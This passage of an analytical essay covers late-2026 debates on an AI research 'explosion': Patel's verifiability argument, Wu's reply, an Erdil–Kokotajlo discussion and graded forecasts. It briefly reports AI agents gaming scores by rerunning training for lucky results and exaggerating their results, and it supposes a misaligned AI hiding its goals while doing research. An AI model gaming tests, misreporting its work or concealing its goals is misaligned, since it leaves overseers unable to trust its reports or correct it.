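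Denain imagined a possible internal warning sign. A pretraining team tracks how much compute each new method saves, and these savings might suddenly become much larger. If other teams had similar results, staff might combine them to forecast much better models before outsiders saw anything. Denain thought this was possible but did not take the recent public alarm as evidence that it was happening.

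Lambert raised another explanation, that a company's culture can change over time and its staff can become more worried without new evidence. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published about two months later, suggests the insiders had some evidence. But it doesn't refute Denain's main point, because a doubling in pace is not a self-sustaining acceleration. Both men stressed their uncertainty.

### Patel's replies to the skeptics

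On 24 November, Patel answered readers who had objected to his prediction of superintelligence by 2030. He conceded that GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but could not do the work of his video editor. But he argued that AI unusually good at machine learning might produce in one year as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting models would be better at everything else too.

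His case depends on whether a computer can check the results of AI research, as it can check a proof. Patel thinks it largely can. One standard measure in pretraining is how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which a computer can calculate. Patel also proposed broader tests, such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

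Cindy Wu, one of the critics, replied that choosing the measure is most of the work. Once a lab trains AI to raise a score, the AI may find ways to raise it without gaining the ability the score was supposed to represent. Someone has to turn a vague goal into a test that is hard to game, and repairing a bad test later takes a lot of resources.

Patel answered that good learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also proved useful for predicting text and making images. Labs developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the models later helped in many other fields. A real advance should therefore show up on many tests at once, which makes it harder to fake.

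That is a good reply to the worry about any single score, but it doesn't fully answer Wu. Past researchers decided which results were worth pursuing before they knew that a method would generalize, and current AI looks weakest at that kind of choice. In Epoch's October test, agents also repeated their training runs to get lucky scores, even though the task had a clear measure.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo, November 2026

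Three days later, Patel published the discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought their probabilities did not differ hugely. They said that even on Erdil's lower estimate, the situation was extreme enough that society needed a plan that made sense, and that the existing plans did not. They also agreed that the US should stop antagonizing China if a safe outcome was likely to need a global treaty.

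They disagreed about what to do right away. Kokotajlo thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend) within a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially. He corrected Patel's suggestion that he expected everyone to be dead by then. Erdil thought it was too early for a pause. This difference can matter a great deal even though both sides call for a plan, because a pause has large drawbacks now and its benefits depend on how soon the danger comes.

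Kokotajlo considered it slightly more likely than not that labs would fully automate AI research in 2027, but said it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot. To put the overall probability of an explosion above 50%, he must put at least one of these two steps well above 50%. For example, an 80% chance of automation in time and a 70% chance of a large acceleration afterwards would give 56%.

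Erdil said the main difference was over the second part, whether a large acceleration would follow automation. But his date of 2040 for full automation suggests that he also gives the first part, automation in time, a lower chance. If he thought automation in time was 40% likely, and a large acceleration after it also 40% likely, the combined probability would be 16%, which is within his stated range.

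Erdil and Kokotajlo also differed over data. Erdil counts the supply of real data as one of the limits on an explosion, and current AI systems need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. Kokotajlo expected this weakness to "melt away relatively quickly" once research accelerated, leaving AI that could learn from any kind of experience. His answer assumes that the acceleration starts before the weakness is fixed. If AI must learn more efficiently before it can do the whole research job, people will have to solve that problem first.

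Erdil said he disagreed with the researcher Paul Christiano on the same question. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He wanted labs to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

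The discussion also covered whether misalignment would slow recursive self-improvement. It plausibly would, because people have to check the work of agents that exaggerate their results, and those checks would become a bottleneck as everything else sped up. But misalignment would not always slow progress, because an AI with its own goals might want more capable AI as much as its developers do, and might do excellent research while hiding those goals. Crude cheating would cause the greatest slowdown, and labs have a strong commercial reason to fix it.

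They also disagreed about how future AI would treat people once it greatly outnumbered them and was far smarter, including how much comfort to take from today's systems, which mostly seem friendly. How AI would treat people affects the danger of an explosion much more than its probability.

The last topic was whether AI research is verifiable. Patel's argument and Erdil's doubts about compute both apply here. A computer can score a finished model without human help, but someone has to train the model first, which may take a lot of compute. Checking a result in mathematics doesn't require comparable compute, so recent progress there is an imperfect guide to AI research.

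### Predictions that have come due, and those for 2027

Both sides have made clear mistakes. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu expected too little from AI. A reader commenting on their offer predicted that AI would reach all seven milestones by 2024, which was much too early for the household robot and the self-driving car.

The AI Futures Project has predicted progress that was too fast in some respects and too slow in others. When it graded *AI 2027* in early 2026, measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved as late as 2029 before an update in early 2026 brought it forward. By November 2026, the group calculated that the real world was about five months ahead of the scenario. The two results measure different things, since the early grading covered many indicators and the later figure concerned how much AI was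 speeding up research. But the reversal within a year shows that a single check on the scenario's pace deserves little weight.

Erdil's predictions for 2027, about Steam games and laundry-folding robots, will not settle his disagreement with Kokotajlo, who would expect the same or more. But the game prediction resembles Patel's proposed test and one of the tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, so its outcome will interest all of them.

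Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 is a better test. Patel summarizes him as expecting superintelligence that year, but Kokotajlo himself called full automation of AI research by then only slightly more likely than not. If labs still need human researchers at the end of 2027, that alone would be weak evidence against him. If labs no longer need human researchers but progress has not accelerated much, that would strongly support Erdil's view of the feedback loop.
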